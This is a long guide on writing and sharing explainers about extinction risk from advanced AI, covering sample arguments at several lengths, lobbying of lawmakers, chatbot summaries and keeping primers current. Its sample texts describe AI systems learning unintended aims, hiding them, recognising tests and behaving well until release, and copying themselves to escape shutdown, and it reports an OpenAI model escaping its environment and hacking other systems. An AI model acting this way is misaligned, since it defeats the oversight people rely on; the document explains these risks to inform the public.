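> Advanced AI could kill everyone, and governments should require independent safety tests before companies release their most capable systems. The leading companies are trying to build AI that can do nearly any mental work. In March 2025, the best systems could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. By November 2026, they could do the same with some tasks that take 27 hours. Engineers don't write the rules these systems follow. They train a system by rewarding answers that get high ratings, and it can get those ratings by doing what people want or by only appearing to, so it may learn aims nobody intended. A capable system with such an aim has a reason to hide it, because people would correct the system if they knew. Some systems can already recognise a test, so one could behave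 well until its release. Outside testers with enough time and access could still catch some faults that a company missed. People could switch off a dangerous system if they noticed in time, but one far more capable than its makers might copy itself to other computers, steal money and pay strangers to help it. If its aims conflicted with human survival, people might be unable to stop it. Nobody knows how likely this is. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, at least half put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or more. Others expect companies to catch these faults in time, or doubt that AI will become so capable. If a 5% chance seems too high to you, you could ask your representative to support a law that requires independent tests. A first letter can be two or three sentences, in your own words, about the part that worries you.

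At 100 words, there is room for only one sentence on most of these points:

> Advanced AI could kill everyone. Companies are trying to build systems that can do nearly any mental work. They train these systems instead of writing their rules, so one could learn aims that nobody intended. If it were far more capable than its makers, it might hide those aims until people could no longer switch it off. Some experts think this will never happen, but at least half of the AI researchers in a large survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or more. You can ask your representative to support independent safety tests for advanced AI.

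This version no longer gives evidence that AI is improving quickly, so Tomas has to take the companies' ambitions seriously without knowing how far they have got. It also doesn't explain how a program could affect anything outside a computer. The point about systems recognising tests had to be cut because a reader who learns that a system can recognise a test and behave well in it will wonder why the writer then asks for more tests, and there is no room to answer.

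The shortest version has 30 words:

> If AI systems become more capable than people, they could learn aims nobody intended, escape human control and kill everyone. Experts disagree about how likely this is. You can ask your representative to support independent safety tests.

Only the claims are left now, without the argument for them. A reader who trusts the sender may want to know more, but the text gives a sceptic no reason to believe them.

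| Part of the argument | At 100 words | At 30 words | What happens if it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could" instead of "will" | Kept | Kept | The writer claims a certainty that nobody has |
| The system is more capable than people | Kept | Kept | The claim seems to be about today's chatbots, and is false |
| Experts disagree | Kept, with a figure | Kept, without one | Readers think the matter is settled |
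| Training can produce unintended aims | One sentence | Only asserted | The danger sounds like a film about evil robots |
| People might not be able to switch it off | One sentence | Only asserted | Readers assume somebody would unplug it |
| How fast AI is improving | Cut | Cut | The danger seems further away |
| How a program could act in the world | Cut | Cut | The danger is harder to picture |

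The first three rows take only a few words and should stay at any length, because without them the text would be false or misleading. The two rows about aims and switching off make the claim credible and need at least a sentence each, so a persuasive text needs at least about 100 words. Thirty words can work as a subject line or as a message linking to the longer version.

### Briefing lawmakers

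Legislators are busy readers too, and they may have to vote on an AI bill even if they have not had time to study it, then explain their vote to constituents.

García Martínez found that 80–85% of the first 70 or so British parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks. One staffer thought ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. Members of the House of Commons typically had three to five staff, who spent much of their time on constituency work, and some members of the House of Lords had none. Hardly anyone in these offices could spend a day reading about AI, so many found a 45-minute briefing useful.

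By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff. ControlAI asked each politician to support a statement that mentions the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. More than 100 parliamentarians signed, although staffers and MPs who saw a draft had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

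The first few were the hardest to persuade. After about 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues and meetings became easier to get.

Several of the lessons apply to written briefings. Politicians have to defend their positions in their own words, so García Martínez gives them short lines they can repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built." They also need arguments they can repeat to anybody, which rules out telling each party something different. Some objections rest on a belief that people don't mention at first. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop it from building a dangerous system, and until that came out, more evidence about the danger would have been irrelevant.

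ControlAI judges its briefings by what lawmakers do afterwards, because polite people will praise almost any briefing. In the first 70 or so briefings, about one in three lawmakers took a public position. In a later assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author counted 125 supporters by May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, and put the success rate at about 48.5% among politicians who weren't already supporters. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 full-time staff, about three of whom worked on the British Parliament. Compared with eight other campaigns, lgonza and the co-author found that ControlAI's had recruited supporters unusually quickly for its size.

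The assessors acknowledge that their group works with ControlAI, and some of their figures came from its staff. The politicians had agreed to a meeting, so they were probably more open to the subject than those who never replied. The higher success rate doesn't prove that the briefings improved, because later politicians could see that colleagues had already signed, and AI was in the news more.

Emails from constituents seem to have done much less. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000, which won about five to ten supporters according to the assessment, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The emails may also have made politicians readier to accept a meeting. Still, the result is discouraging for writers who end an article by asking readers to write to a representative, as the 300-word example does. Readers who can get a meeting would probably achieve more by asking for one.

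Supporting a statement is also a long way from changing the law. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out that bills introduced this way very rarely become law.

The House of Lords Library's official briefing states the uncertainty much earlier than an advocate's briefing does. It explains in a few sentences that some experts think future AI systems could evade human control, and that nobody is sure how likely or serious this would be. The Library's briefing is easier to trust than an advocate's, but it gives a lawmaker less reason to act. A campaigner could borrow its sentence about uncertainty without weakening the request, since a lawmaker doesn't need to be certain of a danger to require a safety test.

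### A report that summarises itself

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* runs to more than 150 pages before its references, and few ministers will read them all. Bengio and colleagues therefore summarised it at several lengths. One page lists seven developments since the previous edition, and a three-page executive summary covers the whole subject. Each section on a particular risk opens with a box of key information and ends with the challenges for policymakers. Many headings are complete statements, such as "Long-term autonomous operation is not yet feasible", so an adviser with two minutes can learn something from the headings alone.

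The executive summary has only three sentences on loss of control. They say that AI systems might come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, that current systems can't yet do this but are getting better at some of the relevant tasks, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The summary doesn't mention extinction, but the full eight-page section reports that some experts consider human extinction plausible and others consider such outcomes implausible. A minister who reads only the summary will miss the main reason some experts treat this risk differently from the rest. One more sentence would have fixed this: "Some experts think that loss of control could lead to human extinction, and others find this implausible."

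The report also makes no specific policy recommendations. This probably makes it more useful to governments that disagree about regulation, but it leaves a lawmaker without a next step. An adviser could add one on a covering page.

Summaries of AI research go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues used evidence from before December 2025, so their judgement that current systems couldn't cause a loss of control is now about a year old. The OpenAI model escaped from its closed environment after that date. The escape fell far short of the scenarios in their report, but a lawmaker should know about it. Anyone who writes "current systems" in a briefing should put the date in the same sentence.

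### Text, video and audio

More people now get news from social media and video networks (54%) than from television (52%) or news websites and apps (51%), according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). The figures come from the Reuters Institute (2026), whose survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets also found growth in online news video. These figures don't measure how well people understand an argument in each format.

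Reading is faster than listening. Speakers usually say about 150 words a minute, while most adults can read well over 200, so the 300-word argument would take two minutes to hear and less than a minute and a half to read. Readers can also skip what they know and go back over what they missed. But some people who would never read 1,500 words will happily watch a ten-minute video that contains about as many, because watching takes less effort at the end of a working day.

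Audio is useful to people whose hands and eyes are busy. Tomas would spend only ten minutes in front of a screen, but he could listen to a podcast for far longer while he shapes loaves. He can't see a table of figures or easily replay a sentence with floury hands, so a script for him should have few numbers and repeat the main point.

Lawmakers and their staff need something in writing, because they may have to quote it or pass it to a colleague. García Martínez takes recent newspaper articles to meetings, and politicians often ask to keep them. A short video can still help explain a single point. García Martínez recommends one, under two minutes long, in which Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, explains the results of an experiment.

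Whatever the format, the conclusion should come early, since people can stop watching or listening as easily as they stop reading.

### Readers who ask a chatbot

Some busy readers will ask a chatbot to summarise an essay instead of reading it. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Of these users, 34% asked for summaries, the most common use in Britain and Canada. So roughly 3% of people get news summaries from a chatbot. The share for long essays could be quite different, since a long essay is more tiring to read than a news story.

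Most people who read a chatbot's version of an essay won't check the original. In the 27 markets where the institute asked about this, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. Fewer than half of those users (4% of all respondents) said they always or often clicked through to the source, and people may exaggerate how often they do.

Researchers have found that chatbots' summaries tend to make claims sound broader or more certain than they were in the original text. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for changes such as turning a result about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general. Three of the models did this in 26–73% of cases, while Anthropic's Claude models didn't differ significantly from the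 original abstracts. The chatbots' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human experts' summaries to contain a broad generalisation. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse.

The test was strict, because it counted a change from past to present tense as a broader claim, which is sometimes harmless. The models are also old. But Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found a similar problem in five systems, four of them newer and most of them small. They had the models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then used another model to judge whether each new sentence sounded more or less certain. When the task was to rewrite a scientific finding as newspaper copy, certainty changed in 44–75% of cases, depending on the model. Across the rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty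 as to lower it. One report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone, and the rewritten sentence gave it as the definite explanation. More careful instructions helped but didn't solve the problem.

Human journalists also exaggerate findings. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that media coverage inflates about 30% of scientific findings.

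Chatbots also make mistakes when people ask about the news instead of giving them a text to summarise. The EBU (2025), an association of public broadcasters, found major accuracy problems in 20% of answers. But in its joint report with the BBC, the share of answers to the BBC's own questions that had a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds of testing.

Extinction may be an especially hard subject for models. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe. None of these experiments used essays about existential risk, and the best current models may do better. But a summary that changes "could kill everyone" to "will kill everyone" does more harm than one that makes a small error about a diet.

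A writer can reduce the danger by putting a short summary at the top of the essay, so that some readers won't need a chatbot. The writer should probably also put the doubt in the same sentence as the claim. A summary can drop the second sentence of "Advanced AI could kill everyone. Experts disagree about the odds" without anyone noticing, but it is harder to shorten "Experts disagree about how likely advanced AI is to kill everyone" without keeping the disagreement. Nobody has shown that this helps, but a writer can easily check before publishing by asking several chatbots to summarise the essay in 100 words and seeing whether "could", the 5% and the disagreement among experts are still there.

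## Writing for informed people who want something to pass on

Busy readers such as Tomas often come across an explainer because someone they know sent it to them. A primer is an explainer written to be passed on this way, complete enough to send on its own. Its readers include both the sender, who already knows the subject and must be willing to vouch for the primer, and the recipient, who didn't ask for it and must be willing to open it.

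### What the sender and the recipient need

Daniel, the graduate student in biosecurity, won't send his father a primer with a bad mistake in it, because his father will take the piece as Daniel's own opinion. A primer therefore has to be accurate enough for an expert, but it can still simplify. Daniel simplifies when he talks to his father, and he won't mind a primer that does so openly.

Daniel's father will read the piece alone, probably on a phone, with nobody to ask about an unfamiliar word or a missing step. It therefore has to define its terms and can't assume he has read anything else first. Because of the curse of knowledge, Daniel's approval is good evidence that the text is accurate but weak evidence that his father will understand it.

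Wording that suits an informed reader sometimes puts off the newcomer they pass it to, or vice versa. "The AI will want to stay alive" is plain, but many experts would object that a system could resist being switched off without any wish to live. "Self-preservation is a convergent instrumental goal" would satisfy them but confuse a newcomer. Both could accept "A system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so it may learn to prevent that."

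Tone matters more in a primer meant to be passed on than in an article that people find for themselves. A father whose son sends him an article full of skulls and capital letters may worry about his son. People who forward something hysterical at work risk looking hysterical too. A writer can still say calmly that AI could kill everyone, as long as they give their reasons and let readers decide for themselves.

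If a primer's last paragraph asks for a donation or a career change, the recipient may suspect that the sender was recruiting all along. A short piece for busy readers should offer a next step, but in a primer it is safer to limit that step to one optional link at the end.

The piece also needs a permanent link that opens on a phone without payment or an account, and a title that makes sense in a message preview. It needs a date so that the sender and the recipient can tell whether it is still current.

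Nobody seems to have tested this list on senders and recipients, although AISafety.info asked people who accepted its argument to try a script on unconvinced friends.

### Thirteen pages, a family guide and two paragraphs

People who know about AI risk keep writing their own primers, which suggests that they can't find one they like. In *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, a forum user copied out pages 137 to 149 of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* so that others could share just those 13 pages. The user had looked for quick ways to explain the subject and found many ways to get it wrong, since leaving out one piece can change what the argument implies. The user recommends printing the pages, because the argument is complicated and screens are distracting.

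In this case a good explanation already existed, but it was 13 pages in the middle of a printed book. Nobody could link to those pages, and few people will read a whole book because a friend liked one part of it.

The excerpt meets several of a sender's requirements. Ord calls the case for AI risk speculative and quotes a prominent critic. He also answers the objections that people could switch a system off and that a program without a robot body couldn't act in the world. But the pages refer back to an earlier chapter, which the recipient doesn't have, and 13 pages is a lot to send someone who didn't ask for them. They would suit Ruth, the retired judge, much better than Ines on her train.

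In 2023, another forum user wrote a guide for grandparents, friends and other people with little or no background. Most short arguments about AI risk are written for readers who roughly know what a language model is. These readers didn't, so the guide explains it in stages. A program that always chose the most common English word would write "the the the". One that chose the word that most often follows the previous word would do better, and one that looked further back would do better still. But there are far too many possible long sequences to count, so engineers train a neural network to estimate which word is likely to come next.

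The guide also tells readers which sections to read first and warns them where it oversimplifies, so an expert can feel comfortable forwarding it. It suggests that families agree on a code phrase in case a scammer calls with a cloned voice, which is useful even to someone who finds the part about extinction unconvincing. Other parts are harder to pass on. The guide says that if you aren't thinking much about AI, you are "probably taking your eye off the ball", which a grandchild can say more easily than a colleague can.

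Other people wanted something much shorter than a book chapter or a long guide. One forum user asked for help with a two-paragraph argument that people could link to, paste into a message or say aloud when someone asked why AI risk was real.

The people who replied didn't agree on a text. One offered a campaign group's paragraph about companies building "godlike AI", but it ends by saying that this needs to stop, so a recipient would probably take it for a petition. They also disagreed about what recipients already believed. A second person thought most people accepted that the risk was real, but someone else doubted that those people had extinction in mind.

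Insiders also find it hard to stop writing for one another. In *veedrac's shortform*, the forum user veedrac describes a similar request and being surprised by how poorly formed the answers were. The one-sentence alternative that veedrac offers depends on the claim that instrumental goals "tend to converge", an idea unfamiliar to most of the AI experts in Field's survey. *The basic case for doom* aims to be brief because so much existing writing is full of parables and complex metaphors. But it then tells readers they needn't believe that AI systems would "acausally trade", a possibility no newcomer would have considered.

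Another writer, who reviewed earlier introductions before publishing a new one in 2026, complained that many of them answered objections only insiders would raise. The writer posted a link to the new piece on a forum. The first commenter said it would have been easier to have the text right there, and the writer reposted it in full. A link may well put off Daniel's father, since even someone already reading a forum about the subject found it less convenient.

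### What makes people share

In *Personal Influence* (1955), the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld developed the theory of a two-step flow, in which ideas go from the media to opinion leaders and from them to other people. They drew on interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, on who had influenced their choices in shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. Opinion leaders came from every level of society and differed by subject, so a woman whose friends asked her about films might have no influence on their politics.

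This fits the way people use primers. Daniel's father may trust him about viruses but ask a niece who works with computers about AI, and a writer can't easily guess whom he will ask. But the women were recalling who or what had influenced them, and their town didn't yet have television. People now get a lot of news directly on their phones, so an opinion leader is less likely to be the first to tell them about something.

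*What Makes Online Content Viral?* (Berger and Milkman, 2011) examined what people choose to send, using all 6,956 articles that appeared on the *New York Times* home page over three months in 2008. A program checked the page every 15 minutes and recorded which articles reached the newspaper's most-emailed list, which about 20% did. Human raters scored a random 2,566 of the articles for how much anger, awe, anxiety or sadness they evoked, and for how useful, interesting and surprising they were.

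The analysis accounted for how long each article had spent in a prominent position. The percentages below show how much an article's chance of making the list changed when it scored one standard deviation above average on a given quality.

| Quality of the article | Change in its chance of making the list |
|---|---|
| Anger | +34% |
| Awe | +30% |
| Practical value | +30% |
| Interest | +25% |
| Anxiety | +21% |
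| Surprise | +14% |
| Sadness | −16% |

These are relative changes. If an article started with a 20% chance, an unusual amount of anger would raise it to about 27%.

Berger and Milkman think that anger, awe and anxiety make people more inclined to act, including by sharing, and that sadness makes them less inclined. In one of their small experiments to test this, 45 people read about an airline that had damaged a band's guitars. Half read that the baggage handlers didn't seem to care and the airline wouldn't pay, and the others read a milder version. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated their likelihood of sharing the story at 5.71 and the second at 3.37.

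Making readers angry would conflict with a primer's need for calm, even if it led them to share it. The newspaper's readers mostly shared articles with people they knew well. When researchers asked 343 of them about the last article they had shared, 42% had sent it to friends, 40% to relatives and only 10% to colleagues. A story about bankers' bonuses, which scored high for anger, lets the sender and the recipient be angry at the same people. An angry article about AI could do the same for two people who already agree, but a primer is for someone who doesn't yet have an opinion.

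Practical value helped almost as much as anger, without the same trouble. The code phrase in the family guide is a good example. Longer articles were also more likely to make the list, so a primer's length may put off the recipient more than the sender. The study is from 2008, when people emailed articles to each other and the news was mostly about a financial crisis and a presidential election, so the percentages could be quite different now.

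Many people share links they haven't opened. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. About 75% of the time, people forwarded a link without clicking on it first. They did this more often when the material was politically extreme or matched their own politics. According to Penn State, where the team was based, the researchers took this to mean that people tend to read only the headline and short description.

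The posts contained links that people had already shared widely, and some users may have read an article elsewhere before they saw it on Facebook. Someone choosing a primer for a parent is also likely to be more careful than someone reposting political news. Still, once a primer becomes popular, many of the people who spread it may know only its title and the line under it, so both have to be accurate on their own. "Why some researchers fear AI could kill everyone" would work better for these readers than "The end of humanity, explained".

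### Two videos from the same team

80,000 Hours has some evidence about sharing from its YouTube channel, AI in Context. Chana Messinger's *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025) compares the channel's film about the *AI 2027* scenario with its next one, about Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, calling itself "MechaHitler". The first film got 8.9 million views, and 4% of its traffic came from outside YouTube. The second got 2.7 million views, and 1.1% of its traffic came from outside YouTube.

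If those are shares of views, about 356,000 views of the first film came from outside, compared with about 30,000 of the second. The first film therefore had about twelve times as many outside views, but only about three times as many views overall. Messinger guesses that the second film was less shareable, because people had passed the first one around in group chats and on social media. She also suggests that the second film's ending was less moving and that a new channel's second video is bound to be less novel.

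The percentages are only a rough measure of recommendations between friends. Traffic from outside YouTube can include people who clicked a link in a newsletter, and 80,000 Hours had promoted the first film in a newsletter that goes to 500,000 people. It also excludes anyone who heard about the film from a friend and then searched for it on YouTube. The topic may explain some of the difference, because the BBC and another YouTuber both had unusual success with videos about *AI 2027*.

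Even so, the guess is plausible. The first film tells a complete story about the future of AI, and two people at Constellation, a research centre for AI safety, said it was the one thing they would recommend to a friend. The second is about a single scandal involving Musk, who is famous and divisive. Some commenters thought it was too hard on him and others too soft, so anyone who sent it to a relative could easily end up arguing about Musk.

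Of the two films, the one people shared more was not clearly the better explanation. A critic complained that it made no argument and thought the other film did better on this. Viewers also watched a larger share of the other film on average. A sender may choose a piece because it is exciting and leave the recipient with a vivid story but no reason to believe it.

Hank Green, a popular science presenter, praised the second film and told his followers to watch it twice so that YouTube would show it to more people. Messinger couldn't see a clear effect on views, though she thinks his recommendation may have brought in subscribers.

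### Keeping a primer current

People may share a primer for years, and some parts will go out of date sooner than others. Ord's explanation of why a system might resist being switched off needs hardly any changes. But in the same pages he writes that even those who urge caution expect human-level AI to be "decades, not years" away, which many of them no longer believe. He also writes that no current system can do anything in his takeover scenario, such as breaking into other people's computers. An OpenAI model has since escaped its closed environment and hacked other systems, so a careful sender would want to rewrite that sentence before passing the primer on.

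A single number can go out of date quickly. Suppose a primer published in March 2025 contained this sentence: "AI systems can now complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour." It would have been about right. METR calls this length of task a model's time horizon, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its first paper on the subject, put the figure at around 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Someone who read the primer that month would have underestimated AI by a factor of about 30 on this measure, and nothing in the sentence would have shown them that it was out of date.

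There are several ways to repair the sentence.

| Remedy | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Date the claim | "In March 2025, the best AI systems could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour." | It stays true, but readers don't know what has happened since |
| Make a claim that changes slowly | "Since 2019, the length of software task that AI systems can complete has doubled more than once a year on average." | It is harder to picture, and the trend could end |
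| Keep the example separate | The slower claim, followed by a dated example in its own paragraph | Somebody has to replace the example |
| Link to current figures | "METR publishes the latest measurements." | Many readers won't click |

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used two of these remedies when they revised METR's paper as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the summary with a newer model, OpenAI's o3, which had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. They kept the claim that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

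That claim has lasted longer than either example, but it has also become dated. At one doubling every seven months, 50 minutes in March 2025 would have become about six hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months, so the slower claim in the table is worded "more than once a year", which was true at the old pace and is still true at the new one.

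Another reason to put the trend before the number is that the trend is less sensitive to errors in estimates of how long people take to finish the tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a forum user called ErnestScribbler repeated METR's analysis with different assumptions about those times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR had consistently misjudged human times by as much as individual people differ from one another, the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62.

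METR (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 14 models after enlarging its set of tasks, and the new estimates were somewhat different. A primer that quotes a time horizon should therefore give the measurement date as well as the model's name.

Experts can't easily predict how long a figure will stay current. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, as Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a new model had raised the record from about five hours to about 12, and the forecast already felt much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours came from different tasks, but it was close to the January forecast. A writer who had revised a primer to match Cotra's expectations in either month could have got it wrong.

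METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a good model for a page that has to stay current. It stays at one address and lists 17 dated changes from March 2025 to May 2026, including the correction of a mistake. It also addresses likely misunderstandings, such as the idea that a system with a two-hour time horizon can work alone for two hours. The figure measures how long the task would take a person. But METR warns that the page doesn't cover every new model, so a link to it may not lead to the latest result.

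None of this helps with copies. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people posting and reposting screenshots of METR's chart, and quotes an engineer at Google DeepMind who called the measure "many people’s first introduction" to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. A screenshot doesn't change when METR updates its page, and the 13 printed pages of Ord don't change either. A writer should put the date inside the chart and in the text, so that copies include it.

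The safest sentences to pass on contain nothing that can go out of date. *The Problem*, an introduction by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement includes no model names, dates or probabilities, so it hasn't become dated. But it also gives no reasons, and a primer made entirely of such sentences would be unconvincing. The institute also forecasts that AI more capable than any human could arrive "in the next year or two" and will probably arrive within two decades. This range will go out of date sooner than the statement, though later than a single predicted year would, and readers need to know when the forecast was made.

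Updating an introduction can create a problem for people who have already shared it. When Daniel sent his father a link, he vouched for the version he had read. If the writer later adds an appeal for donations to that page, Daniel's father will assume that Daniel approved of it. Writers should limit changes on an existing page to corrections, figures and examples, and list them with their dates. A substantially different argument should have a new address.

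How often a primer needs checking depends on what is in it. An annual review isn't enough for a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, because it grows about tenfold in a year. A writer who can't update the piece every few months should leave that number out and use a claim that goes out of date more slowly.

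## Making one piece for everyone or a separate piece for each audience

It is hard to write one piece for everyone because newcomers need every step of the argument, busy readers want fewer steps, and informed people who might share it look for mistakes in the steps that remain. Writers often hope to manage it anyway. For example, 80,000 Hours made its two short 2024 videos, on AI and pandemics, for all three audiences.

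These demands can conflict within a single sentence. Ines doesn't know how companies make AI systems, so "engineers don't write the rules that the system follows" is news to her, and she needs another sentence or two about what engineers do instead. Tomas, reading on his phone after closing the bakery, would rather skip ahead to the danger. A machine-learning engineer will object that companies do write some rules, such as filters that block certain answers. Adding that exception would satisfy the engineer but make the passage longer for Tomas and harder for Ines.

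### When explanations get in the way

Guidance that helps novices can stop helping people who already know the material, or even hinder them. Slava Kalyuga and other educational psychologists have studied this pattern, which they call the expertise reversal effect. The usual explanation is that working memory can hold only a few new things at once, so novices learn more when somebody else organises the material. Experts have already organised it in their own way, and have to fit the guidance to what they know.

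In a 1996 experiment, Danielle McNamara and colleagues gave junior high school students one of four versions of a biology text. The researchers separately varied how clearly each sentence followed from the one before and how clearly each part related to the whole. They tested the students with free recall, written questions and a keyword-sorting task. Students who knew little about the subject did better with a clearly connected text. Those who knew more could gain a deeper understanding from the least connected version, apparently because they had to work out the links themselves.

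Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (2022) suggests that educational writers might leave out words like "therefore" so that students make the connection themselves. This would be risky in an introduction to AI risk, because a student who misses a connection can ask the teacher, but Ines would probably close the page. The benefit for knowledgeable readers is also unreliable, since in some experiments the text's clarity didn't affect their deeper understanding.

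A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues pooled 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, according to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*. People with little prior knowledge learned more when they got more support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while people with a lot of prior knowledge learned less, by 0.428. If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with plenty of support would beat about 69% of novices with little, and the average knowledgeable student with little support would beat about 67% of knowledgeable students with plenty.

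These figures give a rough idea of what happens when one text has to serve both groups. If a share *p* of the readers are novices, adding support changes the average result by

0.505*p* − 0.428(1 − *p*)

This is zero when *p* is about 0.46. With equal numbers of novices and knowledgeable readers, the average rises by only 0.04 standard deviations, although half the readers learn noticeably more and half noticeably less. A writer who looked only at the average would conclude that the explanations made no difference.

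The calculation shouldn't decide how anyone writes an explainer. The studies were about teaching, and students can't skip a lesson as easily as a reader can skip a paragraph. The effect was also smaller in languages and the humanities, and a prose argument about AI may be more like those subjects than like a physics problem. Daniel isn't reading an introduction to learn, so learning less hardly matters to him.

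The effect matters more for people who know part of the subject. A machine-learning professor doesn't need to hear how training works but may never have come across instrumental convergence, so no single level of detail suits them throughout.

### A 16-minute article and a set of 14

AISafety.info has tried both approaches. Its *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* describes an interactive FAQ that the team hoped would become a single resource for everyone from beginners to aspiring researchers. Later, in *Community Feedback Request*, the team asked forum users to criticise two separate introductions it had written for the general public.

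The short version is one 16-minute article that tells more of a story. The team wrote it for someone who will read only one thing about the risk. The long version has 14 articles of three to five minutes each, or 42 to 70 minutes in all, and is for people who are interested in the ideas and want more detailed arguments. Each article should also make sense on its own, so Daniel could answer a single question from his father with just one.

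The team wanted different criticism of each version. It asked whether the short article had an engaging first paragraph, was the right length or demanded too much concentration, and what friends and relatives said about it. For the long version, it mainly asked what to add, cut or emphasise and where the articles were confusing, boring or wrong. The difference makes sense because a dull opening will lose most readers of a short article, while readers of a long one are more likely to get lost in the middle.

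Readers who pick the wrong version of AISafety.info's introduction can easily switch. *Intro to AI safety*, which opens the long version, has a four-point summary and a link to the short version. An early draft of the short version, *A case for AI safety*, ends with a link to the more detailed explanation.

Even so, neither version suits Ines or Tomas. The team describes its readers as busy, but 16 minutes is more than either of them will give. They could read two or three of the 14 articles in ten minutes, but they would get only part of the argument. The draft of the short version also has several paragraphs that Tomas might well skip, about an imaginary AI whose only goal is to keep its owner supplied with coffee.

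An informed sharer may have a different complaint about the same draft. Its subtitle cautiously says that AI "could lead to human extinction", but the draft later compares people facing a hostile superintelligence to a novice facing a chess grandmaster, and adds that how they lose matters less than the "inevitability" of losing. Although this claim is only about what would happen if such a system existed, a sharer who thinks the danger is real but survivable might not want to vouch for it.

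AISafety.info hasn't published what the two introductions cost. Before its soft launch, it ran two fellowships in which a small team of paid editors spent three months improving the site, and it said that further work would depend on funding and volunteers' time. The site now has more than 300 articles to maintain. AISafety.info's team warns in *What are some other introductions to AI safety?* that some older introductions need updating, including Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which has little about the methods behind modern AI. Keeping two versions current is harder, because a fact that appears in both needs correcting twice.

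Nobody seems to have compared what newcomers learn from the two versions. The team predicted that the articles would get between a few thousand and tens of thousands of views, with help from a video by Rob Miles, but views only measure how many people open them. Most of the people the team asked for feedback were already interested in AI safety, so they were poor judges of what a beginner would understand.

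### Which sections to fold

One forum user who replied to AISafety.info proposed folding sections, which show only a title until the reader clicks. Readers have many different objections. An article that answers them all is too long to finish, but a reader won't be persuaded if it leaves out their favourite objection. Folding would let each reader open only the answers they wanted.

The team asked which parts of its articles the commenter would fold, but the commenter hadn't had time to read them. It also asked whether folded sections should work like long footnotes, and whether links to other pages would do instead. The commenter thought footnotes were better for details that few people need. A folded section has a visible title, so readers can see that the writer has dealt with their objection without opening the section. Links interrupt reading more, but they may be better for a detour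 most people won't want.

Visible section titles are an advantage, but they could also lead readers to take the risk less seriously. In the polls by AI Impacts, people who saw a bare list of counterarguments tended to lower their estimates of the risk. A page of unopened sections with titles like "Couldn't we just switch it off?" looks a lot like such a list. Titles that give the answer, such as "Why switching it off might not work", would be safer.

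Writers can also fold too much. Another participant in the discussion had experimented with extreme folding and asked whether it was excessive. The commenter thought it was for a general audience, though some people would love it. A newcomer can't easily tell which of twenty closed sections contains the step they are missing.

### One series with optional depth

Nicky Case, who makes comics and small interactive games that explain ideas, used folding throughout *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* (Case, 2024), a three-part series published from May 2024 to December 2025. Readers in a hurry can follow the main text, while curious ones can click on phrases with dotted underlines to open longer explanations.

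Case had already built the tool that does this. Case explains in *Nutshell* that the extra text opens within the page, so readers don't end up with many new tabs. If the text interrupts a sentence, the tool repeats the sentence afterwards. The inventor Ted Nelson proposed something similar in the 1960s, called StretchText. Adding the tool to a site takes one line of code, but Medium and Substack, two popular publishing services, don't allow it.

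Folding can shut some people out. Coyier (2022), in *Nutshell*, liked the tool but found that it didn't work without JavaScript, the code that makes web pages interactive. People who navigate with a keyboard would also have had trouble closing a section. A writer who folds part of an explainer should check that people can still reach that part with a keyboard, on an old phone and on paper.

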